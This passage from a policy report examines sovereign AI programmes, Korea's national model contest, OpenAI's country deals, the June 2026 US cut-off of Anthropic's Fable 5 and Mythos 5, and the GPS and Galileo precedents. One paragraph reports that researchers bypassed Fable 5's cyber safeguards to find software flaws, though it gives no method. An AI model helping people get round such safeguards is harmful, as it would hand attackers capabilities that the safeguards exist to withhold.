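A week later the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Nexithon Technologies breaks this down into $293 million for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and $373 million for grid connections that could serve a gigawatt. The lender has not disclosed how much Humain has drawn.

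The kingdom is willing to spend billions on AI, but it wants a return and wants outside investors to share the cost. This is a reasonable way to finance data centres, but it would be a strange way to fund a national model that the government wanted at any price, since private investors would expect the model to make money. Still, a share sale alone would not show that the kingdom had stopped caring about independence, because the state has kept control of Aramco since listing it.

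The $3 billion for xAI is Humain's largest known payment. Mistral raised only slightly more in its record funding round. Saudi Arabia bought shares in an American laboratory with money that could have funded a serious attempt to train its own large model, though it would have struggled to hire enough experienced engineers.

A monopoly project on MacAskill's terms would damage Humain's data centre business more than its ALLaM language models. Humain could no longer buy advanced chips unless the kingdom joined, and the project would keep its own computers in the founding states. Tenants such as Mistral and Cohere could train frontier models only with the project's permission. Belfield's alternative of licensed hosts in each member state would suit Humain much better, because Humain already hopes to make money by hosting other people's models. But Belfield compared this arrangement to importing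 enriched uranium, and Saudi Arabia has long resisted promising Washington that it will not enrich its own.

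## Other states: built, adapted and bought AI

India, France, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are doing more than most states. About two-thirds of the world's countries have no AI program large enough for CNAS to count, and many of the rest have a single data centre or language model. The four are more typical in their methods. Most governments with a program are investing in computing, often with American partners, and many that want their own model adapt one that someone else built.

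### How CNAS counts

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) includes only projects that pass three tests. First, a government must have backed the project with both a formal document, such as a law or contract, and something of value, such as money, land or computing time. Second, the government must explicitly aim to treat domestic AI as a strategic asset, whether for security, the economy, or its language and culture. Third, the public contribution must be worth at least $2 million for computing, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. Where a government doesn't publish a budget, the index uses the size of the hardware or model instead. The index starts in December 2022 and excludes the United States and China.

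CNAS set the minimum amounts low to avoid mistaking a small budget for a lack of ambition. As a result, projects of very different sizes count the same. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index's public website, lists a computing centre at the University of Cape Town with a $4.2 million grant as one project and the Abu Dhabi government's $3.54 billion cloud as another. The American company Oracle operates the Abu Dhabi cloud, so a project can count as sovereign even when a foreign company runs it.

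In August 2026 CNAS counted 184 projects in 67 countries, up from a single project in January 2023. Governments started 41 of them in the first half of 2026. Ten countries have nearly 40% of the projects, led by India with 11, while about 40% of the countries have only one. Of the new projects, 80% were for infrastructure, such as data centres and subsidised chips, compared with 62% in the previous six months. This infrastructure can run either foreign or domestic AI.

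CNAS's 40% share for models trained from scratch is higher than the share on its website, which is 21 of roughly 63, or a third. The higher figure may exclude some projects that don't disclose their method. Of the 40 projects that had disclosed it in an earlier version of the data, Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counted 17 that trained from scratch, 19 that built on an existing model and 4 that did both. Most projects that name a base model adapted a foreign open-weight one. Meta's Llama appears in 14 of the 25 that name one, and Alibaba's Qwen now appears in five countries.

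The CNAS index adds up the sums governments have disclosed, which range from early plans to money already paid, and CNAS warns against treating the total as money spent. The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the total, and the top ten countries for about 90%. Outside those ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, roughly what one leading model costs.

It is also hard to tell how many projects governments have abandoned. CNAS labels each project as announced, in procurement, in development or operational, and has no label for cancelled. It revises the index when a government cancels a project, but the published totals don't show how often this happens. Cancellations matter because a government that gave up its own model and went back to buying foreign AI would be good evidence that some states would accept output-only sharing.

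The CNAS index's most important omission for this question is contracts that mainly buy ready-made access, such as an API or a subscription. A state that pays for ChatGPT in every school and builds nothing therefore looks the same in the index as a state that does nothing. The index can show that many governments want some AI capability, but not how many would be satisfied with access.

### South Korea's competition

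South Korea has defined an independent model more strictly than any of the four governments. In June 2025 it launched a competition to build a national foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt) with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. South Korea is not on the list of countries that OpenAI refused to serve, so it could have used OpenAI's models instead.

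The government picked five teams. It planned to cut one about every six months and leave two winners at the end of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Judges gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert review and 25 for users' experience.

In January 2026 the Ministry of Science and ICT cut two teams instead of one. Only NC AI would have been cut on scores alone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026). The ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud, part of the country's best-known internet company, for breaking the independence rule. Naver had used Qwen's encoders, which turn images and sound into numbers a language model can use, without changing their weights.

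The rule lets teams use open-source tools, but they must start from fresh weights and train the whole model themselves with their own data. The model must also be free of outside licensing limits, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Digital Today reports that neither fine-tuned foreign models nor models with "frozen" foreign encoders qualify. Naver argued that it had its own encoder and had made little use of Qwen's, but the ministry said the explanation came too late.

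The Qwen encoders carried no licensing restrictions and Alibaba could not have taken them back, so a government that only wanted a fallback would have had little reason to object to them. The rule makes more sense if the government wanted Korean engineers who could build the next model without help. It may also have wanted to avoid claims that the contest was unfair, because other teams faced accusations of copying. The ministry evidently still trusted Naver, since in September it chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to build a cybersecurity model, with up to 256 Nvidia chips for ten months (The Korea Times, 2026).

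SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time, and the company trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for Falcon, training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. SK Telecom bought the chips itself. The limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggest would have ruled out this training run, while MacAskill's would allow one 500 times as large.

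The ministry let a startup, Motif Technologies, fill a vacant place, and then eliminated it in August 2026. Motif's model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's general index, while the three remaining teams scored between 31 and 37 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 in October, but that score may not be comparable with Motif's because Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time.

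The ministry said Motif's model was somewhat less usable and applicable than the others (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). It praised Upstage for connecting its model to the web portal Daum and for working with a Korean chip company. These are reasonable aims for industrial policy, but a government that mainly feared losing access to the best AI would probably not have dropped its highest-scoring model.

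Public funding was modest until recently. The three remaining teams are getting about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, apparently each, for the second half of 2026. An official valued this at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*).

From March 2027, the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate frontier program, about forty times the value of this half-year's chip support. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. The state would take equity in the companies, which would have to match its money. The sum is close to what Mistral raised from investors in September, but the government has not spent any of it yet.

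The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has argued that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could grow much wider. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that Bae also wants to keep the original competition, because many industries need cheaper, specialised models. He now talks of bringing the competition's models closer to the open-weight models used around the world, which is an easier target than 95% of the leading models' performance.

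*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) cites two critics who doubt that running both programs makes sense. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University said that companies and public bodies would choose the frontier model if it succeeded. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the competition had also begun as an attempt to build a frontier model.

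Korean developers have been much less strict than their government about building on foreign models. They published 1,845 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were built on a Chinese model, 35.9% on an American one and 14.9% on a Korean one (Lee, 2026, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*). Many of these uploads may be experiments, but the figures suggest that developers choose whatever is cheap and easy to adapt.

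Even as a founder in MacAskill's plan, South Korea would not have sovereign control as the ministry defines it, because it could not run the model unless five other founders agreed.

### Apertus in Ticino

Switzerland also trained a model from scratch, Apertus, which is less capable than frontier models. The canton of Ticino trained it further to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout. CNAS presents this as an example of accepting weaker AI in return for domestic control.

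The example doesn't quite fit that description. Llama Scout is also an open-weight model, so Ticino could have run it on its own computers and kept the documents just as private. The Swiss model was also better at this task, so the canton gave up no quality by choosing it. Some of its advantage may have come from the extra training, if Llama didn't get the same.

A closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic might have translated better, but the canton would normally have had to send the documents to someone else's computers. For work like this, metered access is a poor substitute for a copy of the weights, whichever country the model comes from. Ticino's experience also shows that a modest model can be good enough for a narrow job, as many government jobs are.

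### Taiwan's adapted model

Taiwan spent $7.4 million on the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE), according to the legal and policy site Lawfare. Its developers further trained Llama 2, and later Llama 3, on government and business texts in English and in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. They trained the models on Nvidia chips at Taiwan's national supercomputing centre.

This was a cheap way to get a useful model, because Meta had already paid for the expensive part of the training. Upgrading from Llama 2 to Llama 3 also cost Taiwan very little. But Taiwan, like MBZUAI with its Qwen base, depends on the original developer for the next improvement.

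Taiwan could probably have afforded to do more than adapt an American model. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, and CNAS names it as one of the few places with working programs for computing, models and data. It also has a political reason to want its own Chinese-language chatbot. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Taiwan would not want a company in Beijing or Hangzhou to decide how a chatbot describes its status. By adapting an American model, Taiwan can deal with that problem without trying to build a frontier model.

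Kazakhstan took a riskier route with its national model, AlemLLM. The Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical help, and the model is reportedly built on a proprietary Chinese base. If so, Kazakhstan's rights to the model depend on its agreement with 01.AI, whereas anyone can download Llama.

### National agreements with OpenAI

Some governments have bought access to AI directly. OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries program in May 2025 and had 18 initiatives under way by June 2026, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026). About half involve data centres under the Stargate name, and six are only for education. In the education agreements, OpenAI works with ministries and universities to bring AI into national school systems, aiming to personalise lessons and reduce paperwork.

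OpenAI's general terms for partner countries are close to output-only sharing. It adapts its products to local languages and public services, and in some countries it helps finance data centres to run the models there. OpenAI keeps the models, and the partner can't inspect or change them. It has said that it isn't trying to help countries own their models, because it thinks most of them couldn't realistically build competitive ones.

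Iceland gave OpenAI high-quality Icelandic material in partial exchange for access, as part of an effort to preserve the language. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers, so few companies would otherwise have a commercial reason to make a chatbot good at it. A government can therefore get better service in its own languages, which is part of what India wants from domestic models, without owning a model. But OpenAI still decides whether the next version of ChatGPT will handle Icelandic well.

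Malta's partnership covers ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid plan for individuals. It resembles the free subscriptions that Indian phone companies give out, except that it involves a government.

OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in Britain on its own initiative, which shows how little a partner may be able to insist on. Britain was less exposed than some partners would be because it also has working national programs for computing, models and data. The UAE, the first major Stargate partner, also trains its own models. Both governments kept building their own AI despite their agreements with OpenAI, so signing such an agreement does not show that a state is content to depend on the company.

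OpenAI also coordinates the program with the US government and presents it as a democratic alternative to Chinese AI. This may reassure an American ally, but it also means a quarrel with Washington could put the partnership at risk.

### American "sovereign" products

There is now a large market for products that fall between a plain subscription and a national model and are sold as giving states more control. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. Nvidia now reportedly earns about $30 billion a year, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell sovereign versions of their clouds, particularly in Europe.

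| Product | Who runs it | What the customer gains | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud with "sovereignty controls" | The American company | Local data storage and, with Microsoft, its own encryption keys | A US order suspends the service |
| Cloud run by a local partner | A local company using American technology | Some legal protection from US demands for data | The American company stops supplying updates |
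| Disconnected cloud | Local staff with security clearance | Service without a link to the supplier | The software and models become outdated |
| Nvidia "AI factory" | Often a national telecoms company | Chips in local hands and tools for training | US export rules block the next chips |
| OpenAI for Countries | OpenAI | ChatGPT adapted to local needs | OpenAI or the US government withdraws it |

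The cheaper products are better at keeping a customer's data secret than at ensuring continued service. A customer that holds its own encryption keys can make its stored data unreadable to Microsoft, but Microsoft can still turn off the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that, by promising this, the companies in effect admit that the controls do not put them beyond the reach of American law.

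France has two clouds in the second row of the table. Thales, a French defence company, owns most of S3NS, which uses Google's technology. French telecoms and IT companies own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Amazon separated its European Sovereign Cloud from the rest of its network and staffed it with EU residents, but still owns it through German subsidiaries, so the legal protection is narrower.

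Of these products, a disconnected cloud comes closest to making the customer independent of the supplier, and governments mostly use it for defence and intelligence. Amazon has supplied one to the British intelligence agencies. There is some doubt about how disconnected these systems are, and many European defence agencies may still be exposed to an American "kill switch" because they rely so heavily on American suppliers. If the system runs a closed model, the customer has a licensed local copy and must go back to the supplier for a better one.

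Nvidia offers the most control, since the customer gets the hardware and can run any model on it. Meinhardt and colleagues found Nvidia AI factories in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. But a customer that wants to move to AMD or Intel may have to rewrite a lot of its code. Customers also need American permission if export rules cover their country, and Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of this requirement.

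The Stanford researchers conclude that these products more often change the form of a country's dependence on American companies than end it. Their institute has received money from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, so it had no obvious reason to judge the products harshly. The researchers also think the products meet real needs, such as keeping public records in the country and giving local developers their first access to good chips. Governments that buy them seem to pay for slightly more control than an ordinary customer has, and to accept that this control is incomplete.

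### States with no program

About 125 members of the United Nations, not counting the United States and China, have no project in the CNAS index. This does not show that all of them would accept output-only sharing. The 67 countries with projects produce 90% of the world's economic output outside the United States and China, so the others are mostly small or poor. Many could not pay for a data centre, or find the engineers to run one, even if they wanted one.

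The index's recent growth supports this. It listed 16 governments in 2023, most of them in rich countries. The ten that joined in the first half of 2026 include Nepal, Ghana, Cambodia and Papua New Guinea, which had no program three years earlier but presumably were not content without one. Every country that had a project in 2023 has since added another. Governments tend to start programs when they can afford to and then continue them.

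Some of the newcomers behind this growth may be responding to sales pitches rather than to fear of dependence. Nvidia and its competitors have spent three years telling governments that they need sovereign AI, and a minister who buys a small cluster can publicize the purchase. Nearly all the projects are too small to replace foreign AI, so these governments will have to keep buying it.

Some states without a project may have more capability than the index suggests. CNAS leaves out most research grants and very small projects, and it may miss programs that governments have not described in English. It also lists a shared regional program only once, however many countries use it, and the Cape Town centre hopes to serve at least five African institutions by its third year. A ministry can also download an open-weight model and run it on a server it already owns, without any program. It can keep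 using that copy after a cut-off, which Malta could not do with ChatGPT Plus.

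## How governments responded to the June 2026 cut-off

India, France, the UAE and Saudi Arabia all started their AI programs before the United States cut its allies off from an AI model. If fear of a cut-off was a large part of their reason, the cut-off should have led governments to spend more or change suppliers. Six months is long enough to partly check this.

### What the order did

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

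On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

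The order was a letter requiring one company to get a licence before any export of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them. The Commerce Department could presumably send another company a similar letter just as quickly.

The US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. By Anthropic's account, foreign customers lost access over a weakness that gave attackers no new capability.

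On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The European Union waited much longer for Mythos. Anthropic offered it access in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the order ended the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU got access in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

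### Requests for access

Britain spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Few foreign governments had a better case than Britain, which shares intelligence with the United States and whose AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

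At the G7 summit in Evian, France, the following week, Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the leaders it was in both sides' interest that Europeans could safely use the best models, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Her commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

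The Commission also negotiated with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that the EU had to approach the government that could switch the model off rather than the company that made it. The Commission's separate talks with Anthropic continued despite the ban, and the German government had also been in talks with the company, according to Newswav's *Minister*.

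These governments wanted the service back on the old terms or slightly safer ones, and none asked for the weights. A state content with output-only sharing would act this way, but so would a state that wanted its own model and had nothing as good to use in the meantime.

### Calls for independence

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on 14 June that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada and others would be at fault if they "don't take the lesson, don't build out and diversify" (Fortune, 2026).

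In France, the AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, published a note the next day. French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) recommends action in four areas:

- **Industrial policy:** support European suppliers and create demand for what they sell.
- **Computing:** build enough capacity for European models, and keep American companies from taking all of it.
- **Talent:** recruit engineers from abroad while the episode makes Europe attractive.
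- **Models:** develop France's and Europe's own frontier research.

The council also feared that the episode would encourage governments to restrict open-weight models. Such restrictions would hurt France more than most countries, because Mistral's main advantage over American companies is that customers can download its models.

Many of the sharpest comments came from politicians who could not commit money. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Nolan (2026) collected these and similar reactions from Britain and Finland in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

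On 17 June Macron said France would not buy models from American companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch." The same day he also led talks with G7 leaders and technology executives on giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, and he planned to push for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

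A government can consistently want the best model now and a less vulnerable supply later, and threatening to stop buying is a normal way to bargain for better terms. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, made a similar argument on the EU's behalf. *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that he presented EU policy as trusted cooperation with the United States but warned that limits on access could make that policy more defensive.

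### Programs that began before the order

Several large programs look like responses to the cut-off until one checks the dates.

| Program | When it began | What followed the order |
|---|---|---|
| UK Sovereign AI fund, £500 million | April 2026 | Still £500 million in late July |
| Germany's Next Frontier AI, €125 million | May 2026 | Ten teams chosen on 17 July |
| EU Technological Sovereignty Package, an estimated €422 billion | 3 June 2026 | The estimate and the proposed laws predate the order |
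| Canada's AI strategy, more than C$2.3 billion | 4 June 2026 | Carney's call to "build out" |
| French awards to 28 AI projects | Call opened September 2025 | Winners announced 18 June |

The EU package is by far the largest. The Commission proposed Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Total investment is estimated at €422 billion (about $490 billion) over ten years, but the Commission has not confirmed who will provide it. About 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control, and the rest would stay open to any supplier. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington.

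The 10% figure indicates what the Commission wanted nine days before the cut-off, when it was willing to let foreign companies keep supplying most of the market. If the final law raises the figure substantially, that change will be better evidence of the cut-off's effect than any speech made in June.

Carney had announced Canada's strategy ten days before his remarks. It includes C$700 million for a program that subsidises computing for companies building and running AI models, according to CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026). But the government also wants 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12% in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026). Unless Canadian companies supply most of the AI they use, the strategy could make the country more dependent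 on American models.

The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, launched Britain's fund on 16 April to give the country "greater sovereign capability", according to Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty* (2026). By 23 July it had invested in three startups, and EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) still put it at £500 million. Hazell's *UK Sovereign AI* (2026) describes announcements about computing that the government had also made at London Tech Week. The order cannot have prompted those announcements, because it reached Anthropic late that Friday evening, London time.

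Germany's program comes closest to an attempt to build a frontier model. TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026) reported its launch on 25 May. After pitches at the end of June, the federal innovation agency, SPRIND (2026), chose ten teams from five countries in July. Each team can receive up to €26.5 million without giving up shares. The €125 million total could fully fund no more than four teams, and even the full amount is far less than a leading model costs.

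Mistral's September funding round also fits this pattern, because Nolan reported on 16 June that the company was in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion, terms very close to the final ones.

These governments were worried about dependence before the cut-off. Nolan mentions American tariffs and the demand that Denmark surrender Greenland as earlier causes of distrust. By June 2026 many governments had already begun to fund some protection against losing access, which is one reason the cut-off led to so little new funding. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had long been aware of their dependence on American technology but had "never really felt" it.

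### What officials tied to the cut-off

France came closest to backing its statements with decisions. On 16 June, four days after the order, Lecornu announced the €655 million for AI and the wider rollout of the Mistral-based assistant. He also said the domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, would replace data-analysis software from the American company Palantir with a French product from ChapsVision. According to NDTV, he said France should not depend on partners "capable of turning off the tap". Asked about the cut-off in parliament, the government pointed to the Palantir decision, according to the Assemblée nationale's record.

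After the cut-off, France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, chose the French company ChapsVision to replace Palantir. Kurrant's *After The Fable 5 Cutoff, DGSI Drops Palantir For France's ChapsVision* (2026) calls this the clearest evidence that European talk of sovereignty is becoming binding purchasing policy. The choice is less impressive given that Germany's domestic intelligence service had made the same switch weeks earlier, before the cut-off, and that the DGSI had renewed its Palantir contract for three years in December 2025 (The Next Web, *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*, 2026). The replacement will probably take several years, and Palantir said its contract was still in force (Landauro, *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*, 2026). The DGSI could therefore be using American software until late 2028.

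The €655 million also comes through an existing program, France 2030, as the deputy Antoine Valentin noted in a written question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*. The Next Web's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* describes it as a top-up to the roughly €109 billion of mostly private investment that France announced in 2025. Lecornu announced it on the eve of VivaTech, a Paris technology fair where French ministers like to present new projects. The French government's *France 2030* (2026) lists the awards in the table, which were announced at the same fair.

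The government had probably prepared most of this before 12 June and used the cut-off to justify it. The cut-off may still have mattered, because ministers find it easier to defend the cost of moving an intelligence agency to new software when people have just seen an American service disappear.

EU leaders met in Brussels on 18 and 19 June, while the ban was in force, but did not agree on a common response to the cut-off. Their conclusions run to 62 paragraphs and contain nothing on AI models or the cut-off (European Council, 2026). The leaders called in general terms for Europe to reduce its dependencies, and they may have discussed Anthropic in private.

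The EU also plans a €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for technologies including AI and quantum computing. Gupta (2026) argues in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* that Brussels tends to meet its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and to miss them when it relies on private investors, as this fund does. Even if the cut-off strengthened support for the fund, the money is still far from being spent.

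India's proposed frontier fund and South Korea's planned frontier program would be stronger evidence of a change, but neither government is known to have spent any of the money yet. Most of the Korean money would buy Nvidia chips, so the program would make South Korea less dependent on American models but more dependent on American hardware.

### Who went on buying American AI

The EU is the clearest example. It accepted Mythos in September, three months after losing the offer, although officials knew that the US government could withdraw it again. They had a good reason to accept it. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and an agency that defends networks would be at a disadvantage without it.

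Britain also still wanted access but could not count on it. Anthropic reportedly withheld a later version, Mythos 5.1, from the British government's testing body (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

The Gulf states made larger purchases, including Humain's October plan for Nvidia chips and the November agreements between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi. Their summer deals with suppliers that Washington has less control over, such as Humain's with Cohere and Mistral, are the most likely examples of a real change in buying after June, although Humain also had commercial reasons. Both states added the new suppliers while keeping the American ones.

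None of the governments discussed here is known to have cancelled a contract for an American model because of the order. Their public statements changed much more than their purchasing. Those that did buy differently mostly added a second source or sped up a decision already under way.

### Why a longer cut-off could have a different effect

Foreign users lost very little in June. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so hardly anyone had built a service around it, and users could go back to Anthropic's older models or switch to OpenAI's. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals had lost access, but a pilot project a few days old could be paused without much harm. A hospital that had relied on a model for two years and lost every comparable model at once would have a much more serious problem.

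Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told DW on 19 June that investors also expected Washington to lift the ban soon. A government that expects a service back within weeks has little reason to spend billions replacing it. Britain and the EU negotiated while they waited.

The EU's three months without Mythos were closer to a long cut-off, but they are not a good test either, because the EU had never begun to use the model and no European company could have supplied a substitute. Its decision to keep negotiating is therefore weak evidence of whether it would pay to avoid being in that position again.

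Governments may also have responded in ways that do not appear in a budget. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) recommends contracts with several suppliers, which let a government leave any one of them for a fraction of the cost of building its own system, provided it has tested the move. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the company Corridor, said that American firms were rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models from foreign developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. A ministry could do the same with some staff time and a few servers, and nobody outside would notice.

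Governments usually plan a year's spending many months ahead, so a decision a minister made in July 2026 might not lead to spending until 2027. The 2027 budgets will therefore be a better test of how governments responded to the cut-off than anything announced so far.

Christoph gives an example of the longer-term effects of a supply interruption. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals, including photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chip factories need. South Korea responded by finding suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. By using its bargaining power, Japan had made South Korea less dependent on it.

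A long American ban on AI exports could have the same effect, but buyers would have fewer alternative suppliers. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo economic research institute, puts Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at less than 5%, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. For ordinary office work, governments could switch to Mistral's models or Chinese open-weight ones quite quickly. For the strongest models, they would have to turn to China or spend years building data centres with chips that Washington might also refuse to sell them.

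## GPS, nuclear fuel and Intelsat: earlier offers of output without capability

Buyers of AI can choose among several suppliers, so the AI market can't show how states would behave under a monopoly project. Satellite navigation, nuclear fuel and satellite communications are closer precedents. In each, one or a few providers, usually led by the United States, have offered other countries the output while keeping the technology that produces it.

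### GPS: a free signal from a foreign military

The US Department of Defense launched the first Global Positioning System (GPS) satellite in 1978 and had the full system working by 1995. Each satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver uses signals from at least four satellites to solve for four unknowns, which are its three coordinates and the error in its own cheap clock. The receiver sends nothing back, so the United States doesn't know who is using the signal and can't refuse a particular user.

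GPS satellites send an open signal for everyone and an encrypted one for the American armed forces and the allies they choose. The Reagan administration promised the open signal to civil aviation for free in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. But the Pentagon worried that enemies would use it too, so from 1990 it added errors to the open signal, a practice called selective availability. A civilian receiver could then be wrong by about 100 metres.

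President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals on 1 May 2000, and civilian receivers became roughly ten times as accurate overnight. He added that the United States had shown it could still deny the signal in a particular region if national security required it.

The European Commission proposed Galileo, a European system, in February 1999, while the US was still degrading the free GPS signal. EU ministers released the main development money in March 2002, almost two years after the degradation ended. The much better free signal didn't change their minds, because their main complaint was about control. The Commission argued that European transport would come to depend on a system that a foreign military could restrict without consulting Europe. French president Jacques Chirac warned that Europe risked becoming a vassal. The Commission also promised more than 100,000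 jobs and a share of the receiver market, so industrial policy was part of the case from the beginning.

In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, objected in a letter to NATO defence ministers that Galileo might use frequencies close to a new American military signal. In that case, US forces could not have jammed Galileo in a war without also jamming their own signal. In 2004 the EU agreed to change Galileo's signal design, so Europe had to accommodate the United States even on a system meant to make it independent of GPS.

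Private companies were going to pay two-thirds of the cost of putting Galileo into service, but negotiations collapsed in 2007. Charging for satellite navigation is hard when GPS is free. The EU then paid for everything itself, with about €3.4 billion for 2007 to 2013, €7 billion for 2014 to 2020 and €9 billion for 2021 to 2027. The total of more than €19 billion (about $22 billion) includes a smaller system that corrects GPS signals over Europe. The current budget is less than €3 a year per EU resident.

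The EU built Galileo partly as insurance against losing GPS, and Galileo began its first services in December 2016. In the only serious outage so far, it was Galileo that failed, for about a week in July 2019, and few people noticed because their phones used GPS.

Galileo gives some support to the view that states will pay for control, since the foreign alternative was free and already good. But the EU also got extra satellites that improve accuracy in cities, and an encrypted service for its own governments. The €19 billion therefore paid for control and these other benefits together, as in the earlier case of a ministry choosing a domestic AI system.

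Britain had helped pay for Galileo, but the EU barred it from the secure part of the work as it prepared to leave. In response, Theresa May's government began planning a British system in 2018, estimated to cost £3 billion to £5 billion. Boris Johnson's government dropped it in 2020. Britain could have afforded the satellites, but it already had two free signals and access to the encrypted American one. This is a rare example of a rich state seriously considering building its own capability and deciding that foreign output was enough.

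### NavIC and the story of the 1999 refusal

In May 2006, India's government approved a regional navigation system of seven satellites. The system, now called NavIC, serves India and an area about 1,500 kilometres beyond its borders. The approved cost was ₹1,420 crore, about $310 million at the time, which is less than the IndiaAI Mission is due to have spent by March 2027, before adjusting for inflation. Like Galileo, NavIC has an open service and an encrypted one. The main official reason for building it was that India's armed forces shouldn't depend on a foreign signal in a war.

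Indian newspapers often trace the decision to the Kargil conflict of 1999, when Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. In the usual version, India asked the United States for GPS data for the area and Washington refused.

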